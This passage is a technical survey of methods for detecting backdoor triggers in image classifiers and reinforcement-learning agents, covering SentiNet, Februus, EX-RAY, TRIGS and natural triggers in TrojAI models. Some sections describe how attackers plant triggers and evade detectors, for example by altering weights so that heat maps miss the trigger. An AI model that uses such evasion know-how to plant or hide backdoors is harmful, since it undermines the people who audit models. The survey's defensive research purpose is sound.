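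The first pass through step 3 gives an average heat map like the one in the worked example, but computed from the loss instead of the logit. The later steps follow the gradient away from the clean images, so the search can reveal a trigger even if its gradient on those images is small. The method is similar to trigger inversion, but Akhtar and Jalwana want a recognisable picture of the class rather than the smallest pattern that works. Their pattern can therefore contain both genuine features and a trigger, which the inspector has to tell apart by eye.

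In their backdoor case study, they trained three VGG-16 models on ImageNet with visible triggers. In one, a Nike logo made the model label any image "castle". They report that the maps for the target classes contained discernible traces of the trigger, and their examples are for "castle". An inspector who saw a Nike logo among castle features would have good reason to be suspicious.

But Akhtar and Jalwana already knew the triggers, so they were closer to confirming them than searching for them. They didn't measure how often someone who didn't know the triggers would spot the footprint, or how often a clean model's map would contain something equally odd. They also say their study doesn't cover triggers that people can't see.

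Akhtar and Jalwana measured whether the maps captured genuine features, using classifiers without backdoors. Their score runs from 0.1 to 1 for a set of ten classes, and is high when a classifier recognises each map as the intended class. Maps from VGG-16 scored 0.99 on VGG-16 itself, 0.71 on ResNet-50 and 0.81 on DenseNet-121, so genuine features carried over fairly well to the other networks. A planted trigger probably would not, since the other networks never learned it, but they did not run this comparison on the backdoored models.

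The maps are also slow to compute. One map took about 19 minutes for VGG-16 on a single graphics card, so an inspector who didn't know the target class would need about 13 days to compute one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Combining generated images across classes

Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *TRIGS*, use a similar search but have a trained classifier inspect the results. They start from a random image and adjust it for 200 steps to maximize one class's logit, then repeat the process to minimize that logit. Penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels keep the images fairly smooth. A model with $K$ classes gives $2K$ images, which together form its signature.

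The low-score images were more useful than the high-score ones. Hussein and colleagues reason that adding the trigger may be the easiest way to lower the score of any class other than the target, because the trigger pushes the model towards the target class. In a ten-class model with one backdoor, nine of the ten low-score images could therefore contain traces of the trigger, while only one of the high-score images is made to raise the target class's score. For a CIFAR-10 model with a trigger in the corners, Hussein and colleagues show low-score images with visible traces there.

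The method combines the images by computing 11 statistics at each pixel, including the mean, standard deviation, median and two quartiles. It does this separately for the low-score images, the high-score images and the whole set, which gives 33 summary maps however many classes the model has. A second network then learns from labelled examples to distinguish the summary maps of clean models from those of backdoored models. The summaries preserve position, so a trace in the same corner of nine images can show up clearly even if it is faint in each one.

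The table shows the AUC for each version. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet models were convolutional networks, and the ImageNet models were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to relate them.

| What the detector receives | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-score images | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Low-score images | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
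| Both sets of images | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Pixel statistics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Best competing method | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Pixel statistics gave the best results on the two smaller datasets but did worse than the full set of images on ImageNet, possibly because Hussein and colleagues placed the ImageNet triggers at random locations, which could weaken a summary that depends on position. The ImageNet models also had 1,000 classes and a different architecture, so the cause is uncertain. In another test, on Tiny ImageNet, pixel statistics worked very well with randomly placed triggers, so random placement doesn't always make the method fail.

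In the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet experiments in the table, the test models used ten trigger patterns that never appeared in the training models, so the detector did not simply memorise triggers. But training it requires many labelled models. Hussein and colleagues used 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet. In the further test, performance held up fairly well with 250 training models but could fall with 100. When the suspect model had a different architecture from the training models, the AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9.

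### Saliency maps of generated images

Generated images can also serve as inputs for ordinary saliency maps. In *TrojanInterpret*, Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues first added triggers to images and computed saliency maps for them, but found only slight differences between the maps from clean and backdoored models. To increase the differences, they used activation maximisation, which alters an image to raise the model's output for a class. They made one version of each image that raised the output and another that lowered it.

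They generated these images with one randomly chosen backdoored model and pasted random triggers onto them. These triggers took the general form of an attack, such as a patch or faint noise over the whole image, but did not copy the attacker's trigger. They then computed saliency maps of the same images for every model under test and summarised the brightest values in histograms. A classifier trained on labelled models used the histograms to decide whether a model had a backdoor.

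The test models came from a 2022 competition whose organisers deliberately made the backdoors hard to detect. On average over four image datasets, the method detected faint image-wide triggers with 96% accuracy and an AUC of 0.84. For patch triggers, it reached only 62% and 0.57, close to guessing.

Pilipenko and colleagues attribute the poor result to the small size of patches, which change few of the values in a histogram. The histograms also discard pixel positions. A bright patch in the same corner of every map contributes the same values as bright pixels scattered across the picture, so the method can't use a fixed location to tell a trigger from an object whose position varies. The summary maps of Hussein and colleagues keep pixel positions, which may be one reason they did much better on patches. But the two studies used different models, so their results are not directly comparable.

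The good results for image-wide triggers also warrant some caution. The paper reports 96% accuracy and an AUC of 0.84, but a detector with that accuracy on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models must have an AUC of at least 0.92. The two figures may come from different versions of the classifier or from an unbalanced test. The paper's conclusion also gives an accuracy of 97.4%, which does not match the average in its results.

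### Combining gradients inside the network

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, look for a consistent response in the neurons just before the output layer rather than in pixels. For each clean image, they measure how much each neuron contributes to the score of a class that the model did *not* choose. A neuron that contributes strongly to the same wrong class across many images is suspect, because it may be the one that a trigger would activate.

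Taking gradients with respect to neurons in the layer before the output avoids the inactive ReLUs that can keep a trigger from showing up in a heat map of a clean image. If the output layer is linear, the gradient of a class's logit with respect to one of these neurons is the weight that connects them, whether or not the neuron is active. A neuron that responds to a trigger can therefore have a large gradient on a clean image. However, these gradients don't show where the trigger is, because a neuron has no obvious location in the image.

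Sikka and colleagues also argue that a trigger that works despite small changes should be easier to detect. For a two-class model, they prove that training for this robustness concentrates the trigger's influence in a few neurons. An attacker who wants a sticker to work in different lighting and from different angles may therefore make the backdoor easier to detect inside the network.

Their detector then tests the suspect neurons by gradually increasing their activity and measuring the model's accuracy. They expect accuracy to fall quickly in a backdoored model, as the neurons reproduce the trigger's effect, while in a clean model it should fall more slowly. A second network uses the accuracy curves for all classes to decide whether the model is backdoored. Sikka and colleagues report an improvement of about 10% over earlier detectors on more than 1,000 models, with triggers that included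 polygons and photographic filters.

Sikka and colleagues say the neurons they identified also respond to normal images of the target class, which partly conflicts with Gu and colleagues' finding that trigger neurons were active only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues examined an earlier layer of a different model, so the two observations could both be correct. But if a neuron responds to genuine features as well as the trigger, its consistent contribution to a class doesn't distinguish the trigger from those features.

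SRI later built several other detectors, which Reese and colleagues group under the heading of anomalies in attention and attribution. Two of them are trigger-inversion methods. TopoTrigger searches for compact patches in image classifiers, and TIJO searches jointly for a visual trigger and a text trigger in models that answer questions about images. On backdoors that needed both triggers, TIJO raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. Another SRI study found that a trigger word in a backdoored text model draws attention away from the rest of the input.

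*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SRI detector that comes closest to combining heat maps. The detector tests reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. It shows an agent many clean states of a game and, for each state, computes the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of the agent's outputs with respect to every part of its observation. The outputs include a score for each possible action and an estimate of how good the current state is.

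A network called DeepSets then combines the Jacobians $J_1,\ldots,J_n$. In its basic form, it computes

$$D=\rho\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(J_i)\right),$$

where training determines both $\phi$ and $\rho$. The order of the states makes no difference, as with a simple average. But a simple average combines the Jacobians directly, so opposite signs can cancel. DeepSets can first use $\phi$ to extract a pattern from each Jacobian, and then add up how strongly the pattern appears across the states. The version that Reese and colleagues describe also receives a measure of how uncertain the agent is about its next action.

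One example is a game in which the agent must avoid lava. In a normal agent, parts of the map have negative values that discourage it from moving into the lava, but these values are missing in a backdoored agent. The backdoor therefore appears as a change in how the agent treats a genuine feature, and an inspector looking only for an extra bright spot would miss it.

The detector reached an AUC of 99% on the LavaWorld game and 98% on a randomised version, without retuning. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes these environments, whose triggers lie within the range of what an agent normally observes. Such triggers may suit this method, because some clean states could already be close to setting them off. Reese and colleagues suggest using trigger inversion to find more states where the agent is close to failing, and computing the Jacobians there.

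Acharya and colleagues report that the detector also works in new environments and on modified architectures. But the two lava games are closely related, so the 98% result comes from a fairly easy test of generalisation. The detector also needs clean and backdoored agents to train on. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on one type of AI often fails on another, and that adapting a technique to a new domain took their teams considerable work.

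## How can a highlighted region be shown to be a planted trigger?

A heat map shows an inspector which region to examine, but not whether that region controls the model's answer. The inspector can check this by changing the image and running the model again. A large change to the image can reveal an effect that the gradient misses, such as the trigger's effect in the two-feature model.

An inspector can paste the region onto other images to test whether it is enough to produce the answer, and remove it from the suspicious image to test whether the answer depends on it. Both experiments need a candidate region, so an inspector who has only clean images must first use trigger inversion to get a pattern.

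### Pasting the region onto other images

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, describe a detector that uses the pasting experiment. It targets attacks that occupy one compact part of an image and work on many different images. For each suspicious image, the detector goes through these steps:

1. Record the model's answer, $y$. Divide the image into segments, classify each one separately, and keep the two most confident answers other than $y$.
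2. Draw a Grad-CAM map for $y$ and mark everything above 15% of its maximum. Do the same for the two other classes and subtract their marked areas, which should remove the ordinary object and leave the trigger.
3. Paste the remaining region onto a set of clean images and count how many the model now assigns to $y$.
4. Fill the region with random noise, paste it onto the same images, and record the model's average confidence.
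5. Compare both numbers with the results for regions cut from clean images, and flag the image if it falls well outside their range.

The noise controls for the region's size, since a large region can change an answer just by covering the object underneath. If noise of the same shape leaves the model confident, the region's content must be responsible for the change. The comparison uses only clean images, so the inspector doesn't need examples of attacks.

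Chou and colleagues pasted each cut-out region onto 100 clean images. On a face-recognition model with a square trigger, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 images on which the attack worked and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean images. It did worse on the road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues had backdoored, catching 114 of 134 stop signs with a yellow flower and wrongly flagging 19 of 145 clean ones. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the network's coarse 12 × 12 Grad-CAM maps, which probably made the cut-out regions include parts of the image unrelated to the flower.

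The paste test can correct some of a heat map's mistakes, but not when the map misses the trigger. The hospital tag in Adebayo and colleagues' study showed up on a normal model's maps but changed the prediction for fewer than 10% of other images, so the test would clear it. In Lin and colleagues' example, a backdoored model called a harvester a tench, and the map marked the hay instead of the trigger. Pasting hay onto other pictures would probably not make the model label them as tench, so the inspector would wrongly clear the image.

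An attacker could try to keep the map from highlighting the trigger. Chou and colleagues optimised patches to fool a model without being highlighted in its Grad-CAM map, and at best about 10% did both. But they kept the model fixed. A supplier who plants a backdoor also controls the weights, and the altered VGG19 described earlier shows that weights can be changed to make a map highlight the wrong corner.

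### Removing the region and filling the gap

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses removal to protect a running system. It draws a Grad-CAM map for the model's answer, covers the brightest region with a box of neutral colour, and fills the box using a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained in competition with a second network that is trained to detect generated images. The model then classifies the repaired picture. Covering the region without filling it in could lower accuracy by as much as 10%.

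The defender must decide how much of the image to remove. Doan and colleagues chose the largest region that Februus could remove and repair while keeping the accuracy loss on held-out clean images below 2%. The GAN that repairs the image needs only clean, unlabelled pictures for training.

The Februus paper reports tests of the method on four image collections, with triggers such as a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo. The trigger worked on every image before the repair.

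| Image collection | Attack success after repair | Accuracy on triggered images after repair | Accuracy on clean images before repair | Accuracy on clean images after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | 0% | 96.64% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 0% | 91.78% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

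Februus repairs every image without deciding which ones are suspicious, because a car approaching a stop sign must classify it immediately. An inspector could turn the repair into a test by comparing the model's predictions before and after it. The prediction almost always changed for images with a trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, so the prediction probably changed for only a few of them. Februus also removes part of the genuine object from a clean image, but the rest of the object and the GAN's repair are usually enough for the model to recognise it.

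This contrast depends on a local trigger that works on any image. Doan and colleagues also planted a trigger meant to work only on photographs of 50 of the 170 people in the face model. Februus reduced its success on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%, a much weaker result than for the other triggers. The trigger also worked on up to 17.7% of images of the other 120 people. If an inspector pasted it onto equal numbers of images of everyone, it would flip the prediction on at most about 41% of them, compared with nearly all for an ordinary trigger.

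Trigger size also limits these methods, and a tint over the whole image leaves no separate region to cut out. Doan and colleagues report that Februus works on triggers that cover up to a quarter of the image. When Chou and colleagues made patches that covered more than 35% of the image partly transparent, SentiNet could no longer separate them from normal regions, although the patches still fooled the model about 90% of the time.

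### Clean models also have triggers

A region can pass the paste test even if nobody planted it. Chou and colleagues also tried SentiNet on an ordinary VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, using an adversarial patch that made the network answer "toaster". An attacker designs such a patch after training to exploit weaknesses in the model. SentiNet caught 333 of the 338 images on which the patch worked. These detections help someone protecting a running system, since the images are attacks either way, but they are false alarms for someone checking whether the supplier tampered with the model.

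Genuine features can have the same effect. A large picture of a real toaster also makes the network output "toaster", and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves it unclear what should count as an attack.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example, a 25 × 25-pixel patch that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. Placed in the top left corner, it makes a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch would cover about 1.2% of a 224 × 224-pixel image, and a planted sticker could easily be larger and less successful.

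The junco patch only has to change the predicted class from one kind of bird to another, while SentiNet pastes a region onto images of many classes. A patch that turns hummingbirds into juncos may not do the same to trucks, so using a broad mix of images makes the paste test harder for natural triggers to pass. But it also makes the test harder to pass for planted triggers that work only on certain classes, and an inspector would want to catch those.

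Liu and colleagues report natural triggers in up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round. One clean model had two classes of blue octagonal signs with different symbols in the middle. ABS, a trigger-inversion method, found a pattern that caused the model to classify images of one sign as the other, and the pattern resembled the second sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model as backdoored.

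An inspector finds more natural triggers when the search allows larger patterns. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. They could not keep the limit low, because the planted polygon triggers in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. Covering 80% of any image with a picture from another class will probably change the model's answer, but few people would call that a backdoor.

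*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* also reports natural triggers in publicly available models, including a patch for a VGG16 and, for a DenseNet-161, triggers whose appearance varies from image to image. SmoothInv's check of whether a recovered pattern transfers to other images cannot rule out such triggers either, because a pattern can transfer even if nobody planted it.

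### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

The junco patch and a yellow square can both flip a prediction, but the patch does so with features that real juncos have. This suggests comparing the trigger's effect inside the network with the effect of a real image from the target class. If the effects are similar, the trigger is probably natural.

Liu and colleagues show that a direct comparison can mislead. They tested a backdoored model and the clean model with the two octagons. In each, they added a trigger found by ABS to images and measured how far a late layer's activity was from its activity on real images of the target class. The distance was 0.74 in the clean model and 0.59 in the backdoored one, although it should have been smaller in the clean model, where the trigger was natural.

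They then restricted the comparison to the most important neurons. They used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that scores each neuron's contribution to an output, to select the top 10% of neurons for real target images and the top 10% for images with the trigger. Across the neurons in both groups, the distance was 0.22 for the backdoored model and 0.21 for the clean one, so it did not distinguish the two models.

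This may be because neurons that respond to a feature such as a blue octagon can contribute strongly to both classes without helping the model choose between them. Attribution identifies features that matter to a class, but the inspector needs those that distinguish it from another class, which Liu and colleagues' method, EX-RAY, is designed to find.

Call the original class $V$ (for victim) and the target class $T$. EX-RAY needs a few clean images of each and a candidate trigger from a method such as ABS. It splits the network at a late layer, where $g(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$ and $h$ is the rest of the network. A mask $M$ gives every feature map in that layer a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means swapping the whole map between two images and 0 means leaving it alone. The procedure is as follows:

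1. Pair clean images of $V$ with clean images of $T$, and find the smallest mask for which swapping the marked feature maps also swaps the model's answers:

$$h\big(g(x_V)\odot(1-M)+g(x_T)\odot M\big)=T,\qquad h\big(g(x_T)\odot(1-M)+g(x_V)\odot M\big)=V.$$

2. Call the result $M_1$. It marks what distinguishes the two classes.
3. Pair each image of $V$ with a copy that contains the trigger, which the model assigns to $T$, and repeat the search. Call the result $M_2$. It marks what the trigger changes.
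4. Add up the overlap between the masks, taking the smaller of the two values for each feature map. Call the trigger natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

5. If the overlap is too small, exchange the masks and test whether each still swaps the answers for the other's image pairs. If both succeed more than 80% of the time, call the trigger natural anyway.
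6. If every trigger found in the model is natural, treat the model as clean.

Suppose a layer has five feature maps and $M_1=(0,0,1,0,1)$. A trigger with $M_2=(0,0,1,0,0.5)$ has an overlap of 1.5, equal to the total of the smaller mask, so EX-RAY would call it natural at any threshold. A trigger with $M_2=(1,1,0,0,0.5)$ has an overlap of 0.5, a quarter of the smaller mask's total of 2, so EX-RAY would call it planted at a threshold of 0.5.

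The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change an answer by suppressing evidence for $V$ instead of adding evidence for $T$. When Liu and colleagues searched one clean model only for features that turned $V$ into $T$, the mask for the classes and the mask for the natural trigger had one entry in common. The masks shared many entries when the search covered both directions.

### How well EX-RAY works

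The table shows how many backdoored models each method detected and how many clean models it wrongly flagged. For TrojAI's filter triggers, ABS recovers a general image transformation instead of a patch. The DeepLIFT column shows results after discarding natural triggers using the distance described above.

| Models | Backdoored | Clean | ABS alone: caught / false alarms | ABS with DeepLIFT: caught / false alarms | ABS with EX-RAY: caught / false alarms |
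|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 276 | 552 | 254 / 218 | 152 / 11 | 198 / 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 276 | 552 | 260 / 293 | 189 / 21 | 204 / 32 |
| Round 3, polygons | 252 | 504 | 235 / 208 | 162 / 59 | 200 / 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 252 | 504 | 213 / 334 | 78 / 67 | 149 / 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 143 | 504 | 137 / 355 | 84 / 54 | 105 / 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 361 | 504 | 331 / 376 | 203 / 54 | 242 / 46 |
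| ImageNet patches | 7 | 17 | 7 / 7 | 6 / 0 | 7 / 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that it also wrongly cleared 0 to 30% of the correctly flagged models. For polygon triggers in round 2, the number of missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78.

DeepLIFT did better in this larger test than the comparison of two models suggests. In round 2 it left fewer false alarms than EX-RAY, but it also judged many more backdoored models to be clean. Its overall accuracy was 0.837 on polygon triggers, against 0.883 for EX-RAY, and the two were almost equal on filter triggers. Attribution therefore gives some indication of whether a trigger is natural, but it is less reliable than EX-RAY's masks.

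Liu and colleagues tuned the search settings on TrojAI's training models, so the best evidence comes from test models the organisers kept hidden. Adding EX-RAY to ABS raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2, from 0.822 to 0.900 in round 3, and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4. On the round 2 polygons, EX-RAY also cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms from 332 to 73, but it reduced the number of backdoored models caught from 180 to 127.

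The probability that a flagged model is actually backdoored depends on how common backdoors are. For round 2 polygons, a third of the models were backdoored, and 91% of those that EX-RAY flagged really were. If only 1% of the models an inspector receives have backdoors, the same error rates imply that about 17% of the models EX-RAY flags are backdoored, compared with about 2% for ABS alone.

EX-RAY tests whether a trigger resembles the features that distinguish the victim class from the target class, and two of its mistakes follow from this. In one backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and a strong difference between the victim and target signs was that one had a red border and the other a white one. EX-RAY called the trigger natural because it had much in common with the features that distinguish the two signs. In one clean model, two classes were so alike that an arbitrary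 disturbance could move images between them. Such a disturbance need not resemble any of the features that distinguish the signs, and EX-RAY called it planted.

In EX-RAY, "natural" therefore means "made of features that distinguish the two classes", which is only roughly the opposite of "planted". An accidental shortcut could be classified as either. If nearly all the cows in the clean images stand on grass, grass helps distinguish cows from other animals, and EX-RAY would probably classify a grass trigger as natural. If only a few training images showed cats in hats, and none of the inspector's clean images do, a hat trigger would look planted even if nobody had tampered with the data.

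An attacker can exploit the same gap by choosing a trigger that looks like the target class or by training the network to process the trigger as it processes that class. Liu and colleagues tried the second approach on a CIFAR-10 model. At the strongest setting that still gave a usable model, EX-RAY could detect the backdoor only by also flagging 13 of 20 clean models, and the attacked model's accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to 82%. At two weaker settings, accuracy stayed at 87% to 88%, and EX-RAY wrongly flagged 4 of the 20 clean models.

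Planted triggers may also be easier to remove than natural ones. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers that a search had found, then searched again. The average size of a working trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. The difference would make sense if natural triggers use features that the model needs for its ordinary task. But the study covered only ten models and gave no rule for telling the two groups apart, so the result is suggestive but not yet a usable test.

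### Natural triggers in the TrojAI models

TrojAI's organisers worried that natural triggers might be distorting their scores. Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In round 2, they were only 2 of 72.

That is far below Liu and colleagues' 40% for the same round, but the two figures measure different things. The 40% comes from one method's sensitive search of the training models, while the 2 of 72 are hidden test models that many teams' best detectors misclassified. Some of those detectors may already have filtered out natural triggers, as EX-RAY does. A clean model can therefore have a natural trigger without most detectors classifying the model as backdoored.

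Reese and colleagues then compared the settings of the frequently misclassified models with those of randomly chosen groups of clean models. In round 4, the misclassified models tended to have had stronger adversarial training. However, according to Liu and colleagues, the organisers had introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and ABS did produce fewer false alarms in that round at a given trigger size. Adversarial training might remove some natural triggers but make models harder for detectors to judge in other ways. Reese and colleagues caution that they have not established a cause.

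For a more direct test, they tried to create triggers for the traffic-sign models of round 11. They optimised patches on clean and backdoored models to make each model assign all images of one sign to the same wrong class. Some patches went in the background and others on the sign. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, as the planted polygons did.

Large patches in the background worked consistently, apparently because the models treated them as the main sign. Small ones typically succeeded on fewer than 20% of images, though they did better on the sign than in the background. Content also mattered. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time, although plain black ones sometimes did better.

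Small patches on the sign had unusually high success rates on one group of backdoored models. Many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the starting class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches sent images to the same class as that trigger did, and most of the rediscoveries looked like it. After Reese and colleagues removed patches that shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger, the success rates on clean and backdoored models were similar.

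They conclude that natural triggers exist but are weaker than planted ones, which nearly always worked on every image, and that the natural triggers did not appear to interfere with the programme's scores. They also conclude that small patches on the sign reach at most 80% when they share a starting or target class with a planted trigger. This conflicts with the earlier account, in which patches above 80% were rediscoveries of planted triggers. They probably meant this limit for patches unrelated to a planted trigger.

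Even if that reading is right, an inspector should not use 80% as a general dividing line. TrojAI's attackers deliberately made their triggers reliable. The planted square in Sun and Kolter's HTBA model worked on only 54% of images, while the junco patch worked on 78% of hummingbirds. In Grosse and colleagues' clean networks, Neural Cleanse generated patterns that worked on 100% of images. Success rates can be compared only between patterns of similar size, tested on similar images and found with similar effort.

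Reese and colleagues also propose a way to measure natural weaknesses that doesn't involve patches. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. A military base with a soccer field may then look like a school to the model, and the base's owner could build one to fool it. Let $Y$ be the true class, let $Z$ be some attribute of the image that doesn't determine the class, and let $E$ be 1 when the model makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. The weakness created by changing the attribute from $z'$ to $z$ is

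$$\mathbb E[E\mid Z=z,\,Y=y]-\mathbb E[E\mid Z=z',\,Y=y].$$

If the model misclassifies 5% of bases without a soccer field and 45% of bases with one, the weakness is 0.4. This is the effect of the soccer field only if bases with and without one are otherwise alike. If the photographs of bases with soccer fields were also taken from a greater height, the 0.4 would include the effect of height. The inspector also has to think of the attribute in advance and have labels for it. A planted trigger would also score high, because the formula measures how an attribute affects errors, not how the model came to depend on it.

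### The strongest-feature assumption

Each of these tests assumes something about planted triggers. SentiNet assumes that they are small and work on many kinds of image, and EX-RAY assumes that they aren't made of the features that distinguish the two classes. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without knowledge of how natural images are distributed, a trigger is just another feature of the training data.

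Their examples of cats in hats and tennis balls support the claim but don't prove it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a similar claim in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They suppose that clean training examples come from one probability distribution and an attacker may replace some of them with examples from another. A universal detector has to work for any two distributions that differ by at least some fixed amount. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is an attacker against whom it does no better than random guessing, even if it sees all the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. A detector that sees only the finished model cannot do better.

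With a finite number $K$ of possible examples, an error probability of at most $\alpha$ requires a training set of size

$$N\ge \frac{\log 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\log 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta K-1)\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest overlap allowed between the two distributions, where 0 means they share nothing and 1 means they may be identical. There are $K=2^{64}$ possible black-and-white images of 8 × 8 pixels, ignoring labels. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the training set would need at least 1.7 billion images.

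Intuitively, the square root comes from how soon images repeat. Suppose clean images are drawn evenly from all possibilities, while the attacker's images come from a random tenth of them. Any single image could plausibly have come from either source, so the detector can tell the two sources apart only because the attacker's images repeat sooner. As with shared birthdays in a group of people, the first repeat tends to come after roughly the square root of the number of possibilities.

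This imaginary attacker hasn't planted a trigger in the ordinary sense, so the theorem has limited relevance to practice. Real attackers want a pattern that reliably changes the answer, and a detector can look for that pattern. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases. The bound also disappears when $\beta=0$. If yellow squares never occur on clean stop signs, a detector that knows the clean distribution can identify an attack from a single one in the training data. Hat triggers are harder to detect because cats wear hats in some clean images.

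Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning that one more example with the trigger changes the model's output more than one more example with any other feature that occurs in the same number of images. They reason that a model does badly on triggered images if it was trained without the trigger and well if it was trained on enough triggered images, so the output must rise steeply at some point as triggered examples are added.

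To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they train 100,000 models on random halves of the data. For each training image $z$, they fit weights $w_{z,i}$ that predict how the model's output on $z$ changes when image $i$ is in the training set. If $\Phi$ is a group of $p$ images with a shared feature, out of $n$ in total, the feature's strength is approximately

$$\frac1p\sum_{z\in\Phi}\left(\frac1p\sum_{i\in\Phi}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi}w_{z,i}\right).$$

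This score is large when the images in the group help the model with one another much more than other images do. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so Khaddaj and colleagues start from random groups of several sizes and swap images in and out as long as the score improves. They repeat this 1,000 times for each size, rank images by how often they end up in a group, then delete the top 10% and retrain.

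They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks. Accuracy on triggered images ranged from about 11% to 76% before the cleaning and from 83% to 85% afterwards, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better against the first six attacks without training 100,000 models, but it did worse against the last two. Against one of those, its accuracy on triggered images was 71%, compared with 85% for the new method.

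The assumption failed in one of the eight experiments, where the attacker altered 5% of the training images. Half of CIFAR-10 would contain about 1,250 of these, enough for the model to learn the trigger so thoroughly that one more altered image made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was almost zero, even though the attack was very effective. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random 30% subsets instead, but they found the problem by checking the results against the known poisoned images. A real inspector would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which was right.

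All eight datasets contained an attack, so the experiments don't show how the method behaves on clean data. Even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, so an inspector who deletes the top 10% of images would lose useful data, and treating those images as proof of tampering would mean accusing an innocent supplier. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all published defences omit false-positive rates in this way.

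One objection is that a natural feature might be stronger than the planted trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer the planted one. This is reasonable for someone who wants a model that nobody can manipulate, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a supplier can be trusted.

### Is "planted" a fact about the model?

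The two goals call for different definitions. Pichler and colleagues define a backdoored model by its history, as one whose training data came partly from an attacker. A model can therefore count as backdoored even if it learned nothing from the attacker's examples and no pattern changes its answers. The paste test measures only behaviour. Reese and colleagues mark this distinction by calling the patterns found in clean models natural "vulnerabilities" rather than natural "trojans", because "trojan" implies intent.

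Under the historical definition, testing the finished model cannot always show whether a trigger was planted, because a poisoned training run and a clean one could produce the same weights. In practice the weights will usually differ, and a test can look for the differences that attackers tend to leave, but an attacker may be able to hide them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, yet its maker can get any input misclassified by changing it slightly. Doing so requires a secret key, whereas anyone who finds a model's natural weaknesses can potentially exploit them.

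A sticker that makes a road-sign classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs is dangerous whether the trigger was planted or arose naturally, so a company deciding whether to use the classifier may not need to know which it was. Liu and colleagues argue that the trigger's origin still matters for what the company does next. They would discard a model with a planted trigger as malicious, but would keep one with a natural trigger and use it cautiously, or improve its training data if a bias there caused the trigger.

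Evidence of planting is stronger when it comes from the training data. Gu and colleagues had to relabel stop signs as speed-limit signs, so an inspector with access to the data could find many stop signs with the same sticker and the same wrong label. That pattern is hard to explain as an accident. Khaddaj and colleagues' hat attack left every label correct, so the same search would find only correctly labeled pictures of cats in hats.

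## Which triggers escape noise and aggregation?

Noise and averaging work best against a small sticker that always sits in the same corner. To separate a trigger from the genuine features, they rely on four assumptions:

1. The trigger is local, so its gradient falls on a few pixels and can outshine the object.
2. It looks the same and stays in the same place, so it adds up across images.
3. It still works in some of the noisy copies, because a map of copies in which it never fires can't show it.
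4. It differs from the genuine features, so the inspector recognises it once the map marks it.

The table shows which assumptions usually hold for six kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Local | Same pattern, same place | Survives noise | Differs from genuine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
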